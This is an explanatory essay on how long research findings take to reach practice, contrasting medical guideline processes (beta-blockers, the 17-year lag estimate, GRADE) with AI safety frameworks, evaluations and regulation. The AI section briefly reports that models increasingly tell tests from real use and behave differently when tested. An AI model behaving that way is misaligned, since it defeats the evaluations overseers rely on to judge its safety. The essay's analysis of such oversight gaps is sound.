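# How quickly AI safety research becomes standard practice, and what clinical guidelines can teach

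## From research result to routine practice: the stages and the terms

Research translation is the process of bringing a research result into everyday use. In medicine, it covers everything between a laboratory or clinical finding and its effect on patients. Implementation science studies the later part of this process, in which findings enter routine care and become established there. Wilson and Kislov's *Implementation Science* (2022) starts from the observation that proving a treatment effective does not guarantee its use. AI safety research, which studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can detect or reduce it, needs a similar process. Its findings protect people only when someone changes how a company trains, tests or releases its systems.

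The translation lag is the time between two stated points on the path from research result to routine practice. A figure for the lag means little unless both points are given, and the stage labels in the medical literature can cause confusion because papers define them differently. *Global informetric perspective studies on translational medical research* uses "T2" for the step that ends in an evidence-based guideline, while *Implementation research in Primary Care (Part 1)* uses it for a late-stage clinical trial, which comes before any guideline. *How 3D Printing Is Reshaping Translational Research* repeats the best-known estimate, that it takes 17 to 24 years for 14% of discoveries to reach daily practice, but this figure is hard to use without knowing its starting point.

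### The medical chain

The first stage is usually a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference too large to be luck is probably due to the treatment. For example, the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, published in 1982, tested a drug that slows the heart. The investigators stopped the trial nine months early. The National Quality Forum's *Good Measures Improve Clinical Care* reports that 7.2% of heart attack patients on the drug died, compared with 9.8% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 38 people treated.

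Once a result is published, someone has to weigh it against the other evidence. A systematic review does this by summarising all the studies on a question. Reviewers decide in advance how they will find and judge the studies. If the studies are similar enough, reviewers can also pool the numbers in a meta-analysis. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a meta-analysis from the late 1990s found a 23% reduction in deaths with beta-blockers, and attributed it mainly to long-term treatment.

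A clinical practice guideline turns reviewed evidence into advice. A professional society or public body convenes a panel, which rates the evidence (often with a system called GRADE), adds its own judgement and recommends what clinicians should do. This step, writing a finding into a rule that others should follow, is called codification. Guideline panels came to recommend lifelong beta-blockers for every heart attack survivor who could safely take them, but *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* reports that average follow-up in the old trials rarely went beyond one year.

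Guidelines do little by themselves, because hospitals and clinicians still have to act on them. Wilson and Kislov report that Lomas and colleagues in Canada were recognising this early in the guideline movement. Adoption is an organisation's first documented use of a practice, and use can then take years to spread. In 1997, fifteen years after the trial, 62% of US heart attack patients received a prescription for a beta-blocker. AHRQ's *The Impact of Public Reporting*, a slide from the US agency for healthcare research, gives that figure and a later one of more than 96%, and attributes the increase to ten years of measurement and public reporting. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of reporting from the effects of other changes in those years.

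Prescription rates also overstate how many patients get the treatment. Fidelity, which is how closely actual practice matches the rule, is lower. MDedge's *Outpatient Use of Beta-Blockers to Be Measured* reports that 98% of privately insured American patients received a prescription on discharge in 2006, but only 72% were still taking the drug six months after their heart attack. In the small group of patients followed in *Patients’ adherence to optimal therapeutic, lifestyle and risk factors recommendations*, 34 of 97 were on a recommended beta-blocker at the optimal dose at six months, and 11 of 47 at six years.

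Whether patients benefit from a treatment is a separate question, and for beta-blockers after a heart attack the answer changed. Doctors now reopen the blocked artery soon after the attack and prescribe statins and stronger anti-clotting drugs. Patients in the early trials did not have these treatments, so researchers tested beta-blockers again. Cosentino and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally. The rate of death, heart attack or heart failure on beta-blockers was 0.97 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07), so the analysis found no clear benefit. Among 1,885 patients with mildly weakened hearts, the ratio was 0.75, which suggests that beta-blockers still help them.

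The last stage is de-implementation, the deliberate withdrawal of a practice that people should no longer use. A medical reversal is the discovery, through better studies, that an established practice is useless or harmful. Withdrawal also lags behind the evidence. The 2025 American guidelines acknowledged the first large modern trial, presented in 2024, and still recommended early beta-blockers for all patients without contraindications. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that guidelines should drop routine long-term use in patients with normal heart function and no other reason to take the drug. The case is strong, but Jernberg helped to run the 2024 trial, and one combined Danish and Norwegian trial found a 15% reduction in a broader set of events. Guideline panels are also routinely slow. *GUIDE* (2026) puts the typical interval between updates at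 more than two years.

### The AI chain

An AI safety finding starts with an experiment or an incident, such as a deployed system causing harm. Many findings concern training, the process by which a model (the program at the core of an AI system) learns from data. Developers first train a model on very large amounts of text and other material and then refine it. One common refinement method is reinforcement learning, which assigns rewards or penalties to the model's outputs and adjusts its internal numbers to make rewarded kinds of output more likely. Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers and developers read it for signs of deception or other misbehaviour.

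The researchers then publish the experiment, often as a company report or a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). Some results appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its training, testing and limits.

The first rule to change is often an internal procedure, which outsiders seldom see. Uptake at this stage can be informal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon as saying that it publishes at safety conferences "while borrowing learnings presented by other academic institutions at similar venues". A drug company or hospital might describe its use of research in the same way, but medicine also has guideline panels that review the research publicly.

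Some procedures become part of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks are based on if-then commitments, in which the company takes a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

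An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A release-blocking evaluation is one that the model must pass before the company may release it. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta's framework has a "high" risk level at which the company does not release the model and a "critical" level at which it stops development. Amazon's framework allows public deployment once appropriate safeguards are in place. In practice, developers also usually relied on safeguards. In 2025 several could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with extra protections. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested, which makes the results less reliable.

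Beyond the company, governments and other bodies write rules that apply to many developers at once:

- A code of practice sets out agreed conduct, usually on a voluntary footing. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act, and more than two dozen had signed by that December.
- A technical standard sets out requirements that a standards body has agreed through its committees. In the EU a harmonised standard, once officially cited, gives those who follow it a presumption of legal compliance.
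- A law binds everyone in its scope. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for the safety frameworks themselves.

The stages do not always happen in order. A company can change its training the week after an experiment, years before any standard mentions the problem, and a legislature can require a practice that only some companies have tried. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) cites fieldwork in three AI start-ups by Ruster and Davis, who found principles and practices to be "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving", with no single gap between them. The stages still differ sharply in speed. Bengio and colleagues observe that models improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

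### What the AI chain lacks

| Stage in medicine | Who acts | Nearest counterpart in AI | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Hospital, university and drug company researchers | Experiment or incident | Company staff, academics, government institutes |
| Publication | Authors, journals, peer reviewers | Preprint, company report, system card | Mostly the authors or the company |
| Systematic review | Reviewers, often independent of the trials | Rare | A few academic and international groups |
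| Guideline | Expert panel | Internal procedure and safety framework; later code, standard or law | The developer; later regulators, standards bodies and legislators |
| Adoption and fidelity | Hospitals and clinicians, with outside measurement | Compliance with the framework, code or law | The developer, with few outside checks |
| Patient outcome | Researchers who follow patients | Harm avoided | No one systematically |
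| Withdrawal | Panels and clinicians | Revised procedure or amended law | The developer or the legislature |

AI researchers already run randomised trials of how AI affects human performance, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for them. An uplift study, for instance, compares people helped by an AI model with people who have only a baseline such as internet search. But AI research usually lacks the stage after publication, when people with no stake in a result gather all the evidence on one question and say how far to trust it.

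Systematic reviews of AI safety exist, but they tend to answer a different question from medical reviews. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps which risks and remedies the research covers. It draws mainly on peer-reviewed papers, so it tends to miss findings that appear only in preprints and company reports. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) follows the reporting rules that medical reviewers use, but it could not calculate a meaningful pooled effect because the underlying studies used different tests, different assumptions about attackers and different ways of judging results. Cardiologists could pool the beta-blocker trials because a death means the same thing in each trial. Until AI researchers measure the same thing in comparable ways, reviewers can describe the evidence but will struggle to calculate a figure like the cardiologists' 23%.

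The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to an independent synthesis. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. But it makes no specific policy recommendations, so it does less than a guideline panel. To fill this gap, *AI Safety* (2026) calls for governance that makes safety evidence comparable and reusable across organisations, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give a leading role to one of the main machine learning conferences.

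Without that stage, each developer decides for itself which findings to believe. The same company may then run the experiment, write the procedure, apply it and judge the result. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

### Three questions about speed

People who complain that research takes too long to reach practice may be asking how soon a finding becomes a written rule, how soon people follow the rule, or whether following it helps. For beta-blockers, the answers came decades apart. Panels had already written the rule when a third of American patients were still not getting the drug. By 2006, nearly all left hospital with a prescription. Almost twenty years later, trials found no clear benefit for patients with normal heart function under modern treatment.

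In AI, the first question is the easiest to answer because frameworks, codes and laws have dates. Evidence on the second is thin. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 US federal AI requirements. Others may have been implemented without a public record, so the true share could be higher. For company frameworks, Bengio and colleagues report few external assessments and no standardised external audits. They also find limited evidence on whether the rules reduce harm, partly because there is so little incident reporting.

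No study found so far measures the translation lag for AI safety findings as a whole. The nearest is *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which tracks when companies began to disclose AI risks. The share that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies moved together after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, rather than gradually picking up each type of risk from the first company to disclose it. By contrast, when James Coleman and colleagues interviewed Illinois doctors about a new antibiotic in a classic 1950s study, the well-connected ones seemed to have learned about it from one another, although later analysis gave more weight to advertising and drug salesmen. If AI companies respond mainly to shared shocks, the date of a finding may be a poor predictor of when they act on it. But disclosing a risk is very different from adopting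 a remedy, and *Whose Risks Count?* does not cover remedies.

Studies of practice inside companies are more common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies that used interviews, surveys, workshops and similar methods with practitioners, and finds limited training and uneven organisational support. Such studies can explain why a finding stalls, but they rarely give the two dates needed to calculate a lag. Anyone who wants an estimate has to assemble it from dated histories of single findings, incident reports, interviews, audits of company documents, and the records of standards bodies and legislatures. These sources measure the lag between different starting and ending points, so an average of their figures would have no clear meaning.

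## Citation and uptake studies: how long medical findings take

The most repeated figure for how long medical findings take to reach practice is 17 years. *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), a six-page review, produced it by combining uptake studies and citation studies. Uptake studies count how many eligible patients receive a treatment in the years after a trial supports it. Citation studies trace references between publications, for example from a trial report to the first guideline that cites it.

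### How Balas and Boren reached 17 years

Balas and Boren chose nine procedures, each with a landmark trial and a later figure for its rate of use. They divided each procedure's rate of use by the number of years since its trial. The years in brackets in the table are the dates of their sources for the rates of use. The last two columns show the results of applying their method to each procedure separately.

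| Procedure | Landmark trial | Rate of use | Points gained per year | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26.4 |
| Clot-dissolving (thrombolytic) drugs | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45.0 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28.1 |
| Diabetic eye exam | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 20.8 |
| Beta-blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12.1 |
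| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 17.6 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 12.5 |

The yearly gains average 3.2 percentage points. At that pace, use would climb from zero to 50% in 15.6 years. Balas and Boren estimated that evidence takes at least 6.3 of those years to reach reviews, papers and textbooks. They attributed the remaining 9.3 years to the move from textbooks into practice, a figure they got by subtraction rather than direct observation.

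The 15.6 years start when the trial is published. The 17 years start earlier, when the researchers submit their paper to a journal. *Closing the chasm between research and practice* (Green, 2014) gives about six months from submission to acceptance, six more months to publication, three months to indexing in a database, 6 to 13 years to a systematic review, and 9.3 years to use. With the low end of the range for reviews, the total is about 16.5 years. *Making research relevant* (Green, 2008) explained that the 17 years is a sum of steps that different researchers measured in different places, although Balas and Boren call it an average.

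Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, object that the high end of the range for reviews would make the total 23 years. This correction looks mistaken, because the last step is whatever remains of the 15.6 years after the evidence has reached reviews and textbooks. If the evidence takes seven years longer to reach them, the last step shrinks from 9.3 years to 2.3, and the total stays near 17.

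There are two better reasons to distrust the number. The nine procedures would take from 8.5 to 45 years to reach half of patients. Balas and Boren averaged the yearly gains and calculated a single time of 15.6 years from that average. This method gives the fast procedures more influence, and averaging the nine times in the last column instead gives about 20 years. Their table also dates the foot-care trial to 1993, but the article they cite for it came out in 1989. Using the earlier date raises the 15.6 years to 16.7.

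The method also assumes that nobody used a procedure before its landmark trial and that use then rose in a straight line. Neither assumption is likely to be true of all nine procedures. The date used for mammography, for instance, is that of a paper on the effects of screening after ten to fourteen years, so the trial began much earlier. If some doctors were already using a procedure at the start, the estimate is too long for procedures that had passed 50% and too short for those that had not.

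Even a good estimate of the total delay would not show how long each stage took. For diabetic eye exams, the trial appeared in 1981 and the American Diabetes Association published its guideline in 1988. Nine years later, fewer than two in five patients were getting the yearly exam. A faster guideline could have saved at most seven years, and most of the delay came after the guideline was published.

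### The claim that only 14% of research reaches practice

People often quote the 17 years together with the claim that only 14% of research ever benefits patients. Green's 2014 article attributes the 14% to four losses. Researchers never submit 18% of their studies, mostly because the results are negative and they expect journals to reject them. Journals reject 46% of what they receive. Inconsistent indexing hides about 35% of the published papers from database searches, and reviewers leave out half of the rest. That leaves 0.82 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.50, or about 14%.

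The calculation stops at reviews, guidelines and textbooks, and assumes that clinicians eventually adopt everything that gets that far. The 14% is therefore an estimate of how much research reaches the guidelines, and doesn't measure how many clinicians follow them.

Not all of the missing 86% is waste, so 14% is not a success rate for useful findings. A trial in which a drug fails gives clinicians nothing new to adopt, and journals reject some studies because they are too small or poorly designed. Negative results are still worth publishing, and Green regrets their loss, because they often show clinicians which patients or settings a treatment does not suit.

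The 17-year and 14% figures changed meaning as other authors repeated them. Within a year, *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (National Academies Press, 2001) gave the delay as "about 15 to 20 years" and counted it from an earlier point, the discovery of a better treatment. *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies* (Hailemariam, Bustos and colleagues, 2019) presents as current an estimate that practitioners use only 14% of evidence-based findings and take about 17 years to do so. In the original calculation, 14% was the share of all completed studies that reached practice, and every finding that survived review did so. The studies behind that calculation were also decades old by 2019.

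### Different starting and end points

Morris and colleagues tried to bring together every published measurement of lags in health research. They found 23 papers, but few were comparable because they measured between different points. Some measured from ethical approval, others from a patent, the synthesis of a chemical or the first publication. The end point could be a journal article, a guideline or a drug's arrival on the market. Only Balas and Boren's paper measured the lag to use in practice.

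| Field | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Research that made the drug possible | Market | 11 to 67 years, mean 28 |
| AIDS trials | Trial registration | Publication | Median 5.5 years |
| Various | Publication | UK guideline | 0 to 49 years, median 8 |
| Heart disease | Publication | UK guideline | 9 to 14 years, average 13 |
| Mental health | Publication | UK guideline | 6 to 11 years, average 9 |

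Three separate groups arrived at the 17-year figure, but Morris and colleagues show that they were measuring different things, so the agreement is a coincidence and doesn't make the figure more solid. Besides Balas and Boren, one group traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of cited papers. The third gave a range of 10 to 17 years for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale.

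A funder comparing research programmes could rank them differently depending on the lag it assumes. Morris and colleagues describe an estimate that British research on heart disease returned 9% a year in better health, assuming a lag of 17 years. With a lag of 10 years the return would be 13%, and with 25 years it would be 6%.

The lag reported for a treatment can depend on where the count starts. In 1992, Antman and colleagues compared the pooled results of randomised trials of heart attack treatments with expert recommendations at the time. According to Balas and Boren, experts took 13 years to recommend thrombolytic drugs after trials had shown that they worked, and textbooks were more than ten years behind on new treatments. Morris and colleagues take a lag of six years from the same study, counting from a review of the evidence. Both figures can be right, because a review can only appear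 after the trials it pools.

Antman and colleagues also found the opposite error. Doctors gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive treatment for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. A study that starts from successful trials would miss this case because there was no such trial.

### Newer figures from cancer care

Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, repeated the uptake calculation for cancer control. They looked for practices with national data on use and measured the time from the landmark publication until half of the eligible people were receiving the practice. Five qualified: mammography, advice to quit smoking, bowel cancer screening, combined testing for cervical cancer, and vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues (2025), in *So what?*, report that the five took between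 13 and 21 years, with an average of 15, so the three between the fastest and slowest must have taken about 14 years each. These times vary less than those in Balas and Boren's data, though five practices are very few.

A poster on the same project, Khan, Neta and Chambers (2022), *Translating Evidence from Research to Practice for Select Interventions in Cancer Control*, divides each lag into the time before and after the first guideline. One practice had reached half of eligible people four years before any guideline recommended it. A study that treated the guideline as the start of adoption would have dated that practice's adoption too late. The poster explains that the project covers only five practices because data on use over time were scarce and, in many other cases, the evidence had changed too quickly to trace. The sample therefore favours practices with stable evidence, which may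 have spread at a different pace from the rest.

Citation studies can cover far more research. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* (2014) examined the 4,407 papers cited in 22 cancer guidelines. Their average age was 8 years and the median was 6, but the oldest was 88. To estimate the lag between spending and better health, the study added about seven years for the time before publication and after the recommendation, for a total of 15. Almost half of that total therefore comes from an assumption about steps that the citations do not cover. The age of a reference also depends on when a panel last revised its guideline, and some references may be there only as background.

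*High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* (Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues, 2025) measures more directly how long treatments take to be recommended. The researchers used language-processing software to link German cancer guidelines to trial registries and journal abstracts. They found 22 treatments that first appeared in updates from 2022 to 2024 and checked each one by hand. The average time from the start of the first human trial to a recommendation was nine years, and the longest was almost 21.

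The trials took up most of those nine years. Panels recommended a treatment an average of 1.7 years after the results of a phase III trial (a large trial that compares a treatment with existing care) came out. For treatments with only earlier, smaller trials, it took three years. Borchert and colleagues suggest that a large trial gives a panel a stronger reason to update its guideline. At the extremes, one guideline included a trial almost 12 years after publication, and a few panels recommended a treatment before its trial results came out.

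Reviewers spend some of the 1.7 years reading. For one update, on cancer of the oesophagus, they had to screen 3,008 references and kept 81. They still missed six potentially relevant trials because the search terms did not include the drug. Better search tools could speed up screening, but could do little to shorten the years patients spend in trials.

### The case against quoting 17 years

Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, want their colleagues to stop using the 17-year figure. They found that 2,237 papers in PubMed had cited Balas and Boren by April 2025. Of the 135 most recent English-language articles, which they read to see how the citation was used, 77 repeated the 17 years and another 28 cited Balas and Boren as evidence that implementation takes too long.

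Thomson and colleagues correctly point out that Balas and Boren's results differ by procedure and by what counts as reaching practice, so a flat "17 years" misrepresents them. But Thomson and colleagues repeat one of the errors by describing the figure as an average across several studies.

Thomson and colleagues also argue that a number from 2000 is out of date, because there were no smartphones or social media then and implementation science has since acquired dozens of frameworks and a body of specialists. These changes could well have shortened the lag, but they offer no measurement showing this. Khan's average of 15 years for cancer practices is very close to Balas and Boren's 15.6. The two samples overlap, since both include mammography and bowel cancer screening, but the similar averages don't support the idea that everything has sped up.

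Their remaining objections concern how people use the number. Calling 17 years a scandal implies that someone knows the right pace, which nobody has established, and it makes change in a health system look linear. Those are good reasons to drop the slogan, but the lag is still worth measuring, provided that researchers state the start and end points and include findings that never reached practice.

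### Counting the findings that nobody has adopted

All five of Khan's practices had passed 50%, and all 22 of Borchert's treatments had entered a guideline. Samples like these leave out findings that haven't yet reached those points. The missing findings are mostly slow ones, so the average delay comes out too short.

Suppose researchers follow five findings for four years. Organisations adopt three of them, after one, two and three years, and have not adopted the other two by the end. The median lag for the adopted findings is two years. The researchers should also account for the other two, whose lags they know are longer than four years. Statisticians call such observations censored.

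The standard way to include findings that have not yet been adopted is the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the share of findings still unused at each point in time. Each time a finding is adopted, the method multiplies the previous share by the fraction of findings under observation that remain unused.

| Year | Unused findings under observation | Adopted that year | Share still unused |
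|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The share of findings still unused drops below half in the third year, so the median lag is three years. Leaving out the two unused findings gave a misleading median of two years.

In this example, simple counting would give the same answer, because the researchers followed all five findings for long enough. The method is more useful when the findings differ in age. If one of the two unused findings is only 18 months old, it counts among the five at the end of the first year, then drops out of the calculation at 18 months. At two years, one of the remaining three is adopted, which brings the unused share to 53%. At three years, one of the remaining two is adopted, which brings it to 27%. The median is again three years, and the calculation has used everything known about the newer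 finding.

In an Australian study that Morris and colleagues include, Stern and Simes took research projects that a hospital ethics committee had approved between 1979 and 1981 and checked in 1992 which had been published. Morris and colleagues give a range of 3.9 to 5.7 years for the time to publication of projects with positive results. For projects with negative or inconclusive results, the range is 6.9 years to infinity, because so many were still unpublished. Averaging only the published papers would have made these projects look far quicker than they were.

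The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that findings that drop out of observation have the same prospects of adoption as those that remain. This assumption fails if newer findings spread faster than older ones did. Some findings can no longer be adopted, perhaps because a better treatment has replaced them, and treating them as if they still could be would overstate how many findings eventually reach practice. Researchers can instead use a related method that counts replacement as a separate outcome. If fewer than half of the findings are ever adopted, there is no median lag to report.

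*Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for measuring lags with these methods. It covers 159 reports of trials of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production in people with chronic kidney disease. The researchers will measure each lag from the date the results first became public, whether in a journal, a preprint or a trial registry. They will work through the papers that cite each report, oldest first, until they reach a recommendation that used the results. If a systematic review used the results first, they will follow the citations of that review as well. The rules are strict enough for another team to repeat the work, which is not true of the 17-year figure. Alper owns the company behind the study's software, and the foundation running the study wants to show that computer-readable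 evidence speeds up the process.

The protocol acknowledges a weakness in the sample. The reports all come from the evidence reviews for an existing guideline, so every one has already been used. The Kaplan-Meier method can account for censored findings, meaning those not yet used, but there are none here, and the method cannot correct for trials missing from the sample.

This is a particular problem for one of the planned analyses, which compares reports from before 2000, 2000 to 2011, 2012 to 2019 and after 2019. A report from 2021 could enter the sample only if the guideline's reviewers picked it up within a few years, whereas a report from 1995 could have waited decades. Recent lags would therefore look shorter even if nothing had changed. A fair comparison would start from all the trials published in each period and give each group the same number of years to reach a guideline.

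### From a lag to its cause

Citation studies can cover thousands of papers with little effort and can show how quickly guideline panels respond to evidence, but not what clinicians do. Alper and colleagues note that clinicians may ignore a guideline, or may learn about a treatment from marketing or medical education without one. Uptake studies do measure use, but only for the handful of well-known practices for which someone has collected national figures for years. The 50% threshold is also arbitrary, and Balas and Boren themselves asked whether it was good enough to count as success.

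Neither design can separate useful work from idle waiting. Morris and colleagues distinguish the two at each step on the way to practice. For example, a trial takes time because patients need to be followed, while a finished paper may just sit in a queue. A single figure for the time from first trial to guideline adds the two together. To find out what could have gone faster, researchers have to date each step and learn what happened in between.

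A short lag is also not a good result in itself. Doctors who gave lidocaine without waiting for evidence had no lag. If Balas and Boren had included lidocaine among their procedures, it would have counted as a success.

Studies of how long AI safety findings take to be adopted can run into the same problems. A sound study would first list findings published by a given date, and only then look for signs of adoption. Starting from practices that companies have announced and working back to the research behind them is easier, but it would leave out every finding that companies ignored.

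## How guideline panels grade evidence and write recommendations

Fast adoption helps patients only if the finding is sound. Medical guideline panels judge this in public, and many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They first rate the certainty of the evidence, then separately decide how strongly to recommend a treatment. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), lists the World Health Organization (WHO) and NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, among the bodies that regard GRADE as best practice.

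Before GRADE, organisations graded evidence and recommendations using their own incompatible schemes. *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations*, the 2004 article that introduced GRADE, notes that the same evidence and recommendation could be graded "II-2, B" in one scheme and "C+, 1" in another. Guidance on GRADE itself was then published in many papers over 20 years, and some of it went out of date. In *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025), Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's founders, introduces Core GRADE, a seven-part *BMJ* series that reduces the system to its essentials.

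### Asking the question and pooling the studies

A panel first breaks its question into population, intervention, comparison and outcomes (PICO). For example, among people who caught pneumonia outside hospital (population), do anti-inflammatory drugs called corticosteroids (intervention) lead to fewer deaths (outcome) than care without them (comparison)? The outcomes should also include harms, such as high blood sugar. If the panel settles the list of outcomes before it sees the results, it cannot pick the ones that make the drug look good. Under *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025), panels also consider whether the effect might differ between groups of patients.

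Reviewers then carry out a systematic review and, where they can, a meta-analysis. They put the results in a table with a row for each important outcome. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, allows at most seven rows. The table gives absolute effects as well as relative ones, because a drug that halves a risk might lower it from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a meta-analysis of randomised trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 6 to 52).

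Before rating this evidence, the panel has to say what it wants to be certain of. It can ask whether corticosteroids prevent any deaths, or whether they prevent enough deaths to matter. For the second question, it sets a threshold at the smallest difference that patients would consider important.

### Rating certainty

GRADE has four levels of certainty. The definitions below follow *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*. The wording follows *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a review that used GRADE's standard phrases.

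| Certainty | Meaning | How reviewers word the result |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is almost certainly close to the estimate | The treatment reduces the risk |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | It probably reduces the risk |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | It may reduce the risk |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | The effect is very uncertain |

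Panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome. The same trials may give high certainty about deaths, which are easy to count, and low certainty about quality of life, which is hard to track for years.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, while evidence from observational studies, in which nobody assigns the treatment by chance, starts with a low one. Observational evidence starts lower because people who receive a treatment may differ from those who do not in ways that affect their health, and statistical adjustment may not remove all these differences (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*). Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating.

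Risk of bias is the reason that takes the most work to assess. It refers to flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting patients know which treatment they were getting or losing many of them before the end. Guyatt and colleagues advise sorting the studies into low and high risk and checking how much each group contributes to the pooled result. If high-risk studies carry more than about 55% to 65% of the weight, reviewers usually lower the rating. If there is enough low-risk evidence, they compare the two groups. In one review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, six high-risk trials suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while three low-risk trials with more than three times as many patients suggested a reduction of one day. The reviewers relied on the low-risk trials alone and did not lower the rating.

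Imprecision means that the confidence interval is too wide to settle the question. For deaths from pneumonia, the interval of 6 to 52 fewer deaths per 1,000 lies entirely on the side of benefit, so a panel that asks whether corticosteroids prevent any deaths would not lower its rating. If the panel instead decides that a worthwhile treatment must prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval includes effects that are too small, and the rating drops from high to moderate, assuming the evidence has no other weakness. With a threshold of 5 deaths, it stays high. The certainty rating for the same trials therefore depends partly on a value judgement. Reviewers usually lower the rating by two levels if an interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

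Inconsistency means that results differ between studies and nobody can explain why. Indirectness means that the patients, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in the question.

The last reason is publication bias. US regulators judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials to be positive, and journals published all but one of those 38. Of the other 36, which regulators judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished and 11 appeared as positive. The journals therefore contained 48 apparently positive trials and three others. Reviewers can seldom check the regulator's files, so Guyatt and colleagues suggest suspecting publication bias whenever all the studies are small and industry funded most of them.

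Observational evidence can also move up. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists three reasons:

- The effect is very large. Core GRADE suggests considering one level up if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which would justify one level.
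- A larger dose goes with a larger effect. This can mislead. Studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.
- The remaining differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller than it is. Core GRADE drops this reason and keeps the other two.

### From certainty to a recommendation

A panel can be highly certain that a treatment works and still recommend against it, because the benefit may be too small to justify the side effects. According to *Core GRADE 7*, a panel that advises individual patients should mainly consider the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness matter more when a panel advises a whole health system.

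Many panels work through these points with an evidence-to-decision framework, a form for recording a judgement on each one. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a 2026 guideline on children's allergies, also used the form to consider how serious the problem was. Readers who disagree with a recommendation can then see which judgement they would change.

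A strong recommendation for a treatment means that its benefits clearly outweigh its harms, and a strong recommendation against it means the reverse. *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future* calls a strong recommendation a "just do it" instruction, because all or almost all well-informed patients would make the recommended choice. A conditional (or weak) recommendation means that most would but many would not, so the doctor needs to discuss it with the patient. Panels usually write "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones. Evidence of high or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, while evidence of low or very low certainty leads to a conditional one.

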